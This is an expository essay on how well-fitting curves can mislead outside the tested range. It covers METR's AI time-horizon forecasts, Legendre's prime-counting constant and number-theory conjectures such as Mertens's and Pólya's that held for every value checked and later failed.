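# How well-fitting curves mislead about AI capability beyond the tested range

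## Fitting a curve and reading it outside the tested range

Curve fitting means finding a formula that closely matches a set of measurements. Epidemiologists fit curves to case counts, engineers to the wear of machine parts, and AI researchers to the test results of AI systems. A fitted curve summarizes many measurements in a few numbers, but forecasters mainly use it to estimate values that nobody has measured. The formula can be used to calculate a value for 2030 as easily as one for last year, and the calculation doesn't show which of the two has measurements near it.

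The tested range is the span of inputs, such as dates, model sizes, task lengths or numbers of attempts, for which measurements exist. Extrapolation means using a fitted curve to predict values outside that range. Many extrapolations succeed, but others fail after a long run of excellent agreement. For example, Legendre's formula for counting prime numbers used a constant fitted to the tables of his day, which turned out to be wrong for large numbers.

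### Choosing a form and tuning it

An analyst fitting a curve first picks a functional form, which is the type of curve, such as a straight line. The line y = a + bx has two adjustable numbers, called parameters, where a is the height at x = 0 and b is the slope. The analyst then uses the measurements to choose the parameters. In the method called least squares, the analyst takes the residuals (the differences between each measurement and the curve at that point), squares them so that misses above and below do not cancel, and chooses the a and b that make their sum smallest. When each measurement is a pass or a fail, analysts usually choose the parameters that would have made the observed passes and failures most probable. Both methods use the measurements only to choose among curves of the form the analyst has already picked.

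In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it, and its usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the measurements from their average)

An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time. A weakness of R² is that adding a parameter to a least-squares fit can raise it but never lower it, because the new parameter can always be set to have no effect. A form with as many parameters as there are measurements can often pass through every one of them but swing wildly in between, which statisticians call overfitting.

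Testing a curve on held-out data, which the analyst leaves out of the fit and then tries to predict, gives a fairer score. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, applied this test to its own statistics. Its standard method gives each AI model a curve of success against task length, with one parameter for the curve's position and one for its steepness. METR (2026) refitted these curves many times, each time leaving out one family of similar tasks and then predicting the model's results on that family. Giving each AI model its own steepness must match the results used in the fit at least as well as one shared value does, but the shared value predicted the held-out families better.

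### Between the measurements and beyond them

The held-out families in that exercise mostly contained tasks of familiar lengths, so it tested interpolation, which means reading a curve between measured inputs. Interpolation is safer than reading the curve outside the tested range, but it can also go wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's best-known measure of AI progress, tested AI models on one set of tasks that take people up to 30 seconds and another set that starts at about a minute. A prediction for a 45-second task falls in the gap. Results on either side limit how wrong the prediction can be, but the paper reports a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two sets that its smooth curve does not show.

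An extrapolation has measurements on only one side, and the further it goes beyond them, the more its prediction depends on the functional form. The closest an analyst can come to testing it in advance is a range-held-out test, which fits the curve on the lower part of the tested range and scores its predictions on the upper part.

Asymptotic behaviour is what a quantity does as its input grows without limit. It may grow for ever, shrink towards zero or settle near some fixed value. Two formulas can agree closely over a range and have completely different asymptotic behaviour. For example, curve A, 100x ÷ (x + 10), and curve B, 66.7 × (1 − 2^(−x/5)), could both describe a test score out of 100.

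| x | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| 40 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 66.7 |
| Limit | 100 | 66.7 |

From x = 0 to x = 10, the curves are never more than about half a point apart, while on a test of 100 tasks, one task changes the score by a full point. If curve A is the truth and someone measures it without error at every whole number x from 1 to 10, curve B has an R² of 0.9995 on those ten measurements but is wrong by 24 points at x = 100.

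Any set of measurements can be fitted equally well by curves that approach different limits as x grows. If a curve matches every measurement up to x = 10, so does the same curve with the term C × x^20 ÷ (x^20 + 100^20) added. At x = 10 the added term is about C divided by 10^20, which is too small to detect for any ordinary C, but by x = 300 it is nearly all of C. Because C can be any number, the measurements alone don't determine the limit. Narrowing it requires something beyond the measurements, such as a preference for simple formulas or a theory of the process that produces the numbers.

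### Five functional forms

Most curves that researchers draw through AI results belong to one of five types.

| Form | Formula | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | Rises (or falls) by the same amount per unit of x, without limit. |
| Exponential | y = a × 2^(x/d) | Doubles every d units of x for ever, and so overtakes any straight line or power law. |
| Logistic | y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | Starts like an exponential, reaches half its final height at x = m and levels off at L. |
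| Hyperbolic | y = a ÷ (c − x) | Shoots up to infinity as x approaches the finite value c. |
| Power law | y = a × x^b | Grows without limit if b is positive and shrinks towards zero if b is negative. |

The logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, is S-shaped. As it levels off, it approaches but never passes a ceiling, L.

Two of the other forms become straight lines on logarithmic axes, where each step along the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. An exponential becomes straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law when both axes are. This is convenient because people judge straightness well by eye, but it also makes large errors look small. If each unit on the vertical axis is a factor of ten, a point 0.3 units above the line is about twice the fitted value.

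The revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to keep the hyperbolic form as a candidate, even though it reaches infinity on a definite date. Kwa and colleagues measure AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, however long it took them, would have no longest task, so its score would be infinite from the day of its release.

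### Where AI results run out

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they extend the results in four directions.

The most familiar direction is release date, where people use the scores of successive models to predict how next year's will do. Another is training scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss (its error at predicting text) or its score to its size, data or compute, and its users want it to hold for models larger than any they have trained. One of METR's test tasks requires this kind of extrapolation. An AI agent must choose the best design for a language model trained with 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, and predict its loss, after experimenting only with runs below 10^16, a fiftieth of that size. The third direction is task length, from jobs of minutes or hours to jobs of weeks. The last is the number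 of attempts, or the budget, because a test may allow only a few tries while users outside it can make as many as they can afford. Kwa and colleagues plotted success against spending and found that every model they studied did better with a larger budget, though most reached a plateau far below the maximum allowed.

Evaluators have to extrapolate beyond what they measured, partly because their work informs decisions about models that do not exist yet. Many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities, and work on a safeguard that takes a year to build has to start before the capability arrives.

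The other reason is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and the benchmark no longer separates them. METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. An evaluator needs some tasks that a model fails in order to bound its ability from above, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks help, but each needs long and expensive human attempts for comparison, and success on realistic long work is often too complicated for a program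 to check. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

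### How METR computes a time horizon

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 50% time horizon, which means the model is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually works several times faster than a person on the ones it completes.

The calculation starts from how long tasks take people. METR assembled about 170 tasks for the 2025 paper, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times that differ by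 ratios more than by fixed amounts, except for 21 tasks whose length METR's researchers estimated themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

In the first stage of curve fitting, each AI model gets its own logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. If t is the task's length, the estimated chance of success is

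p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve gives 80% on a 15-minute task, 67% at 30 minutes, 33% at two hours and 20% at four hours. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This logistic curve falls, whereas the S-shaped growth curve rises. The two ends of the logistic curve are known in advance because a success rate must lie between 0 and 100%.

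A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and that those times are known exactly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes the first assumption, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) relaxes the second.

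In the second stage, each AI model is a single data point, with a horizon h and a release date. METR fits a straight line to log h against release date by least squares. A straight line in log h is an exponential in h, so the slope gives a doubling time. In the original version, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR calculated the interval by repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The revision, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives 207 days. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings.

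The exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic trends fitted poorly. With only 12 frontier models in the sample, Kwa and colleagues thought any form with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. A critique titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* disputes that the sample can determine the curve's shape.

They then extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. This prediction goes beyond the tested range in two ways. It assumes that the trend will hold for years after the last model in the sample, and that the scale of human time will keep its meaning for tasks more than five times longer than the longest in the set, which took about 30 hours.

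The forecast date for one-month AI depends far more on the slope of the line than on its height. Starting from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, the authors put one-month AI about 4.8 years after that model's release. If every horizon were half as long as measured, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. The two-year interval covers only the scatter in the measurements and some choices of method. It leaves out any future change in the trend and any difference between the test tasks and real work, which the authors say account for most of their uncertainty.

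## Legendre's formula for counting primes

A formula can be badly wrong outside the tested range even when the measurements lie very close to it. The best-known example comes from number theory. In 1808 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published a formula for the number of primes up to any number x. It agreed with the largest printed tables to within a quarter of a percent. Legendre's formula used the constant 1.08366, but the correct value as x grows without bound is 1.

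### The tables and the formula

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The number of primes up to x is written π(x), where π is unrelated to the circle constant. For example, π(10) is 4, because the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Primes gradually become rarer. About one in 4 numbers up to 100 is prime, one in 6 up to 1,000 and one in 8 up to 10,000.

Legendre's first attempt continued that pattern. Crespo Mir and Bernués (2022) consulted the original editions for *El Logaritmo Integral* and reproduce a footnote from 1798 that gives the proportions as 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10 for the first five powers of ten. Each extra zero adds 2 to the denominator. The true step is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so at ten billion the footnote's rule gives one prime in 20 numbers, while the true figure is one in 22. Legendre also proposed a more general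 formula there, with two unknown constants, and encouraged other mathematicians to find them.

By the second edition he had values for both. One of them was 1, which leaves

π(x) ≈ x ÷ (ln x − 1.08366)

where ln x is the natural logarithm, the power to which 2.718... must be raised to give x. Legendre compared the formula with the tables of Georg Vega, which listed the primes up to 400,000, and printed the results for 16 limits between 10,000 and 400,000. At 10,000 both columns say 1,230 (Legendre counted 1 as a prime). At 100,000 the formula gives 9,588 and the tables 9,592, and at 400,000 the figures are 33,854 and 33,861. The largest gap is 25, at 300,000. The formula is too high at seven limits, too low at eight and exact at one, so the residuals show no obvious lean, and R² for the 16 counts is 0.999999.

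The third edition, in 1830, extended the comparison to 1,000,000, and the formula still agreed well. According to Goldfeld's *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, Niels Henrik Abel had already told his teacher in 1823 that Legendre's law was perhaps the most remarkable theorem in all of mathematics.

### Gauss's logarithmic integral

Carl Friedrich Gauss had been working on the same question privately. In 1791 the Duke of Brunswick gave him, at fourteen, a book of logarithm tables that also listed the primes up to 10,009, as Tschinkel (2005), in *About the Cover*, recounts. Gauss counted primes a thousand numbers at a time and concluded that near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime. To estimate how many primes there are up to x, one adds up that density along the way. The result is the logarithmic integral:

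li(x) = the integral of 1 ÷ ln t, from t = 0 to t = x

The integral li(x) passes through t = 1, where 1 ÷ ln t is infinite, and mathematicians have a standard convention for handling that point. Some start the integral at 2 instead, which lowers every value by about 1. Adding 1 ÷ ln t for each whole number from 2 to x gives nearly the same answer. Unlike Legendre's formula, li(x) has no constant to fit to the tables.

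The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is 13.81551. Subtracting Legendre's constant leaves 12.73185, and a million divided by that is 78,543. The true count of primes is 78,498, so Legendre's estimate is 45 too high. The logarithmic integral gives about 78,628, which is 130 too high. Replacing Legendre's constant with 1 makes the divisor 12.81551 and the estimate 78,030, which is 468 too low. On this evidence, Legendre's formula is the best of the three by a wide margin, and the version with 1, the constant that is correct in the long run, is the worst.

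The same calculation at larger limits gives a different ranking. The last three columns show by how much each estimate misses the true count.

| x | Primes up to x | Legendre's constant, 1.08366 | li(x) | Constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,229 | +2 | +17 | −11 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 | −4 | +38 | −80 |
| 1 million | 78,498 | +45 | +130 | −468 |
| 10 million | 664,579 | +561 | +339 | −3,120 |
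| 100 million | 5,761,455 | +6,549 | +754 | −21,151 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | +69,985 | +1,701 | −145,992 |
| 10 billion | 455,052,511 | +690,493 | +3,104 | −1,040,540 |

Between a million and ten billion, the error of Legendre's formula grows about 15,000-fold, while the error of li(x) grows about 24-fold. At ten billion, Legendre's formula overestimates the count by 690,493 primes, more than 200 times the error of li(x).

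As a percentage of the true count, the error in Legendre's formula is 0.06% at a million and 0.15% at ten billion. It reaches a maximum of about 0.16% in the low trillions and then shrinks towards zero, because ln x keeps growing while the constant subtracted from it stays fixed. The formula is therefore accurate enough for a rough count of primes at any size. The error matters to someone who wants the exact law, or who takes the constant's five decimals as a fact about the primes.

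### The term that the constant absorbed

Legendre's formula is exact at a given x if the constant takes the value

B(x) = ln x − x ÷ π(x)

so one can calculate this number at each x and watch whether it settles down. Legendre in effect claimed that it settles at 1.08366. To see what it really does, start from li(x), which tracks π(x) so closely that the difference does not affect the limit. Repeated integration by parts turns li(x) into a series. Writing L for ln x,

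li(x) ≈ (x ÷ L) × (1 + 1/L + 2/L² + 6/L³ + ...)

Dividing x by this gives

x ÷ li(x) ≈ L − 1 − 1/L − 3/L² − ...

and therefore

B(x) ≈ 1 + 1/L + 3/L² + ...

*Asymptotic expansions of the prime counting function* (Elliott, 2018) gives the same result for the true count of primes. The distance of B(x) from 1 behaves like 1 ÷ ln x as x grows. B(x) therefore converges to 1, but very slowly, because halving 1 ÷ ln x requires squaring x. The term is 0.072 at a million, 0.036 at a trillion, and 0.018 at a trillion trillion.

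| x | B(x) | The same with li(x) in place of π(x) | 1 + 1 ÷ ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0736 | 1.1855 | 1.1086 |
| 100,000 | 1.0876 | 1.1285 | 1.0869 |
| 1 million | 1.0763 | 1.0973 | 1.0724 |
| 10 million | 1.0710 | 1.0787 | 1.0620 |
| 100 million | 1.0640 | 1.0662 | 1.0543 |
| 1 billion | 1.0566 | 1.0573 | 1.0483 |
| 10 billion | 1.0504 | 1.0505 | 1.0434 |

B(x) keeps falling just as slowly. *Effective estimates for some functions defined over primes*, a 2022 paper, shows that B(x) stays below 1.04 from 1.7 trillion onward, and below 1.035 only from 60 trillion onward. By the series above, B(x) reaches 1.01 when x has 45 digits and 1.001 when x has 436 digits.

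Anyone who fits a single constant over a limited range will therefore get 1 plus roughly the average of the vanishing terms over that range. Between 10,000 and 400,000, the range of Legendre's first comparison, 1 ÷ ln x falls only from 0.109 to 0.078. A constant can approximate a quantity that changes so little, and small adjustments hide the remaining variation. The fit gives no sign that part of the constant comes from terms that vanish as x grows. The value 1.08366 describes the primes up to a million well, but treating it as a limit is a mistake.

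Replacing Legendre's constant with the correct value, 1, does not fix the formula for ordinary values of x. The new formula omits the terms that vanish as x grows, and at ten billion those terms still account for about a million primes. It becomes more accurate than Legendre's version only when B(x) is nearer to 1 than to 1.08366, which happens a little above 500 billion. The logarithmic integral is more accurate than either because it includes all the terms of the series, each shrinking at its own rate.

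### Why 1.08366 looked settled

In the table, B(x) also rises between 10,000 and 100,000 and then barely moves for a while. If the count of primes were exactly li(x), B(x) would have fallen steadily, from 1.19 at 10,000 to 1.13 at 100,000 and 1.10 at a million, and a careful analyst might have noticed a decline that large. The actual values differ because there are slightly fewer primes than li(x), and this shortfall lowers B(x) most at small x.

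Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper on the primes explains most of the shortfall. It implies that li(x) estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes of primes, and so on. There are 168 squares of primes up to a million, and half of that is 84. The higher powers bring the total to 99, out of the 130 by which li(x) overshoots. The remainder is irregular fluctuation. The overshoot persists from 8 to 1,000,000, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it does not continue for ever.

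Riemann's paper also led to a smooth approximation to π(x) that allows for these prime powers. *Asymptotic expansions of weighted prime power counting functions* (Elliott, 2020) uses it to draw B(x) without the fluctuations. The smooth curve peaks at about 1.08356, near x = 217,000, and by 475,000 it has fallen only to 1.0828. Legendre's first tables ended at 400,000, on the flat top of the curve, and his constant is within 0.0001 of the peak.

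Hiary and Paasche (2022), in *The Legendre Approximation and Arithmetic Bias*, searched the work of Legendre and his contemporaries and found no direct account of how he chose the constant 1.08366. They then tried to reconstruct his method by averaging the formula's error over every prime from 3 to 1,000,000 and finding the constant that makes the average zero. The average error is about −9 at 1.08 and about +7 at 1.085, and it reaches zero at 1.08279, which is 0.00087 below Legendre's value. Errors in the data could explain a gap that small, because Legendre's own count of the primes up to a million was off by 28 and the printed tables he cited were off by 6.

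The reconstruction is plausible, but Legendre published 1.08366 in 1808, and the first printed table of primes up to a million, by Ladislaus Chernac, appeared only in 1811. Hiary and Paasche note that Legendre may have used an unpublished table of his own. Elliott's explanation doesn't require such a table, since the curve is already flat within the range Vega covered. The two accounts are compatible, because on a flat stretch almost any sensible way of choosing the constant gives nearly the same value.

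Hiary and Paasche also asked what constant Legendre would have found if li(x) had been an unbiased estimate of the prime count. The same method then gives about 1.104, which is further from 1 than the constant he published. So the vanishing terms pushed his constant above 1, and the shortage of primes relative to li(x) partly offset their effect.

The shortage did make the better formula look worse. The values of li(x) were too high at every limit in the tables, by a growing amount. Legendre's errors were smaller and fell on both sides of zero, as one would expect from a constant chosen to balance them. An analyst who did not know about prime powers and judged the two formulas by their errors up to a million would have rejected li(x), with good reason.

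Holding out the larger limits as a test would not have caught the problem either. Suppose Legendre had used only his ten limits up to 100,000 and chosen the constant by averaging B(x) over them. With correct counts, that gives 1.076. The formula then misses the counts at his six larger limits, up to 400,000, by at most about 35 primes, in totals that run from 13,848 to 33,860. The vanishing terms depend on ln x, which grows by only 12% as x quadruples from 100,000 to 400,000, so the held-out limits barely extend the range in the variable that matters.

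More data would have shown which formula was better, but estimates differ on how much more was needed. Hiary and Paasche say that Legendre's formula loses its lead at around three million and is noticeably worse beyond six million. The first figure is too early, because at three million Legendre's formula is about 96 too high and li(x) is about 155 too high. Zagier's *The First 50 Million Prime Numbers* puts li(x) permanently ahead after five million, and the two formulas cross just below that point. Johann Burckhardt's tables, the largest in print for decades, had reached three million by 1817, so they ended short of the crossing.

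### Gauss's objection

In December 1849 the astronomer Johann Encke sent Gauss a formula for counting primes. *A History of the Prime Number Theorem* (Goldstein, 1973) includes an English translation of Gauss's reply. Gauss had already compared li(x) with counts of primes up to three million. After reading Encke's letter, he looked up Legendre's formula in Legendre's book and calculated its errors at six values of x, half a million apart.

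Gauss found that the errors of Legendre's formula were smaller than those of li(x) at every limit. But he noticed that "they seem to grow faster" and thought it quite possible that they would overtake the errors of li(x). He then computed B(x), the constant that would make Legendre's formula exact, at each limit. Goldstein's student Edward Korn later used a computer to find mistakes in Gauss's counts. The total at three million was about 70 too low. The table shows Gauss's constants beside those calculated from correct counts.

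| x | Gauss's constant | From correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.090 | 1.085 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.077 | 1.076 |
| 1,500,000 | 1.076 | 1.081 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.075 | 1.080 |
| 2,500,000 | 1.072 | 1.076 |
| 3,000,000 | 1.073 | 1.078 |

Gauss's own figures fall at almost every step, while the corrected ones rise and fall and end only slightly lower than they began. The counting errors had made the downward trend look cleaner than it was. Gauss said that the constant appeared to decrease on average, but that he dared not guess whether its limit was 1 or some other number. He added that its excess over 1 "might well be a quantity of the order of 1/log n", which is correct.

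Gauss also had a reason for preferring li(x) that did not depend on the residuals. He expected a simple law to govern the density of primes near a number, with the total count following from it. li(x) comes from a density of 1 ÷ ln t, which is a very simple formula. Legendre's formula for the total implies a density of roughly 1 ÷ (ln t − 0.08366), and nobody could explain why that constant should appear.

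### Chebyshev's proof

By then, the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev had already proved that if B(x) has a limit, the limit must be 1. This rules out 1.08366 without counting any more primes, although he did not prove that the limit exists. Crespo Mir and Bernués date the reading of his paper at the St Petersburg Academy to 24 May 1848, a year and a half before Gauss's letter.

A short modern version of the argument uses a result that Franz Mertens proved in 1874. For every prime p up to x, calculate (ln p) ÷ p and add the results. Mertens showed that the total always stays within a fixed distance of ln x, however large x becomes. Now suppose that B(x) settles at some constant c. Then:

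1. The number of primes up to t is close to t ÷ (ln t − c), so the density of primes near t is about 1/ln t + (c − 1)/(ln t)².
2. Multiplying that density by (ln t) ÷ t gives 1/t + (c − 1)/(t × ln t).
3. Adding this up to x gives a total of about ln x + (c − 1) × ln(ln x).

The quantity ln(ln x) grows without limit, although very slowly. So c must be exactly 1, because otherwise the last term would eventually take the total outside the fixed distance that Mertens's result allows.

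Chebyshev himself used infinite sums over the primes, but he relied on the same kind of constraint. The argument above succeeds where the tables could not because it uses a fact that holds at every size of x. With Legendre's constant, the surplus in step 3 is 0.08366 × ln(ln x), which is only 0.26 at ten billion and does not reach 1 until x has about 67,000 digits, so no list of primes could ever show the contradiction directly.

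Mathematicians could prove that B(x) has a limit only after Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that π(x) grows like x ÷ ln x, and de la Vallée Poussin then put a bound on the error. Chebyshev acknowledged that Legendre's formula fitted the published tables very well, but said the tables were too small to decide between it and the logarithmic integral. He expected the difference to become noticeable only above ten million, further than anyone had then counted.

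## Mathematical patterns that held for every number checked and later failed

Some false patterns have no adjustable constant. The best-known are simple rules about whole numbers that matched every value mathematicians had computed, often over ranges far longer than Legendre's tables.

### The logarithmic integral and the primes

Gauss's estimate li(x) is larger than π(x) at every x anyone has checked, and calculations by Jan Büthe cover every x up to 10^19. For a long time mathematicians conjectured that the rule had no exceptions, as Revers (2025) recounts in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. For some positive constant c, there are arbitrarily large x at which

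π(x) − li(x) > c × √x × ln(ln(ln x)) ÷ ln x

and others at which li(x) leads by as much. His proof gave no way to find such an x.

Riemann's 1859 formula also shows how the primes can overtake li(x). It is easiest to read after scaling the difference:

(π(x) − li(x)) × ln x ÷ √x ≈ −1 + a sum of waves

The −1 comes from the squares of primes and puts li(x) ahead. The waves come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of them, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2 and so differ only in their imaginary part, or height. A zero at height γ produces a wave of size about 2/γ, which repeats each time ln x grows by 2π/γ.

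The lowest zero has height 14.13, so its wave has size 0.14. As Hiary and Paasche point out, that is much too small to cancel the −1, and the other waves are smaller still and usually out of step. Even if the largest waves all peaked at the same x, it would take 21 of them to add up to more than 1. But the sizes of the infinitely many waves add up to infinity, and Littlewood showed that enough of them repeatedly peak close together to outweigh the −1.

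### Where the first reversal lies

In 1933, Stanley Skewes gave the first upper bound on the smallest x ≥ 2 for which the number of primes up to x exceeds the logarithmic integral li(x), assuming the Riemann hypothesis. In 1955 he gave a larger bound without that assumption. Later work lowered the bound enormously.

| Year | Mathematicians | A reversal occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis | below 10^(10^(10^34)) |
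| 1955 | Skewes | below 10^(10^(10^964)) |
| 1966 | Lehman | near 10^1165 |
| 1987 | te Riele | near 6.66 × 10^370 |
| 2000 | Bays and Hudson | near 1.398 × 10^316 |
| 2015 | Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel | near 1.397 × 10^316 |

Nobody can count primes up to 10^316. R. Sherman Lehman's method instead takes a weighted average of the scaled difference over a short interval. The averaging almost removes the waves from high zeros, so a computer can add up the rest. If the average is positive, the prime count must exceed the estimate somewhere in the interval. In one calculation with two million zeros, the waves add up to 1.0066. Subtracting the 1 and an allowance of 0.0061 for errors leaves 0.0004, so the average is positive. Revers also shows that the prime count then stays above the estimate for more than 4.6 × 10^154 consecutive whole numbers.

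These calculations prove that a reversal happens near 1.4 × 10^316, but not that it is the first. Revers looked for earlier candidates and listed 13 places where the waves nearly cancel the −1. The closest, near 10^190, falls short by about 0.03. The plots have limited resolution, and Revers thinks it would be very difficult to rule out these places.

The bounds have not changed in 2026. Bailleul, Hayani and Untrau (2026), in *A Wasserstein metric approach to generalized Skewes' numbers. I. Prime number races*, place the first reversal between 10^19 and 1.39 × 10^316, and say that most mathematicians expect it near the upper end. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers*, an introductory paper from November 2026, rounds the upper bound to 10^316.

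### How rare the reversals are

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated how often the number of primes up to x exceeds the logarithmic integral li(x). They measured this as a share of the ln x axis, on which the stretch from 10 to 100 counts as much as the stretch from 10^18 to 10^19, and got about 0.00000026, or one part in 3.8 million. By this measure, li(x) is almost always larger, though not always.

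Their calculation treats the waves as independent, like clock hands turning at unrelated speeds. The chance that the waves' sum exceeds 1 is then the long-run share of reversals. The calculation requires the linear independence hypothesis, which states that no combination of the zeros' heights with integer multipliers adds up to exactly zero unless every multiplier is zero.

How rare a pattern's reversals are in the long run doesn't determine when the first one comes. *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions* (2025) compares related patterns, including one about the sum of 1/p over the primes p. Under the same assumptions, reversals of this pattern are exactly as rare as reversals of the li(x) pattern, but the first probably comes near 1.9 × 10^215, about a hundred powers of ten earlier.

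### The Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if any prime divides n more than once. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all whole numbers n from 1 to x. In 1897 Mertens computed M(x) by hand up to x = 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1.

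The evidence that |M(x)| stays below √x looked strong. If coin tosses decided the signs, M(x) would lie outside that limit about a fifth of the time, but according to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), computation to 10^16 shows |M(x)| staying below 0.571√x once x passes the first few dozen numbers. A stricter limit did fail within the range that computers could check. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, describes how von Sterneck proposed a limit of half of √x for x above 200 and Neubauer found an exception near 7.76 billion in 1963.

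Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved Mertens's own conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample. They argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose the conjecture is true. Then the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero repeats, so M(x) ÷ √x is a sum of waves in ln x, one for each zero. There is no fixed −1 to overcome.
2. The sizes of all the waves add up to infinity, so the sum exceeds 1 if enough of them peak together.
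3. Finding such an x amounts to finding a point of a high-dimensional grid close to a given target. A 1982 algorithm for finding short steps in such grids made the search practical.

The search showed that M(x) ÷ √x rises above 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for others, which contradicts the Mertens conjecture. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) later extended these bounds to 1.826 and −1.838.

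The first counterexample is still unknown. A theorem of János Pintz, applied to the earliest data, shows that it lies below e^(3.21 × 10^64). *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) used newer grid algorithms to lower the bound to e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. The 2026 computations leave that bound unchanged. They include M(x) at x = 10^25, where the total is only 8% of √x.

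Kim and Nguyen's bound also contradicts an extrapolation that Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune made in 2004. They studied the peaks of |M(x)| ÷ √x and proposed that they grow like half the square root of ln(ln(ln x)). That curve reaches 1 at e^(5.15 × 10^23), their estimate for the first counterexample. The new bound has an exponent 26,000 times smaller. At the new bound, the formula gives 0.974, but Kim and Nguyen found a peak of 1.007. The curve is almost flat there, so an error of about 3% in its height was enough to put the exponent off by that factor. Kim and Nguyen think the result seriously damages the formula's credibility. Other mathematicians have proposed faster growth, but a single early peak doesn't settle which proposal is right.

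### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onward, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, while 1 has none and counts as even. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 by adding up waves derived from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Lehman found an explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that the smallest is 906,150,257. Numbers with an even count of prime factors are in the majority for most of the next 338,000 limits, then return to the minority.

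Here too a fixed term favours the rule, and the waves occasionally outweigh it. After dividing by √x, the fixed term is about −0.68. The largest wave is about half that size, whereas for li(x) it is only a seventh of the fixed term. Fewer waves therefore need to line up to break the rule, and it first fails at ln x = 20.6, compared with somewhere near 728 for li(x).

### Why more checking adds little

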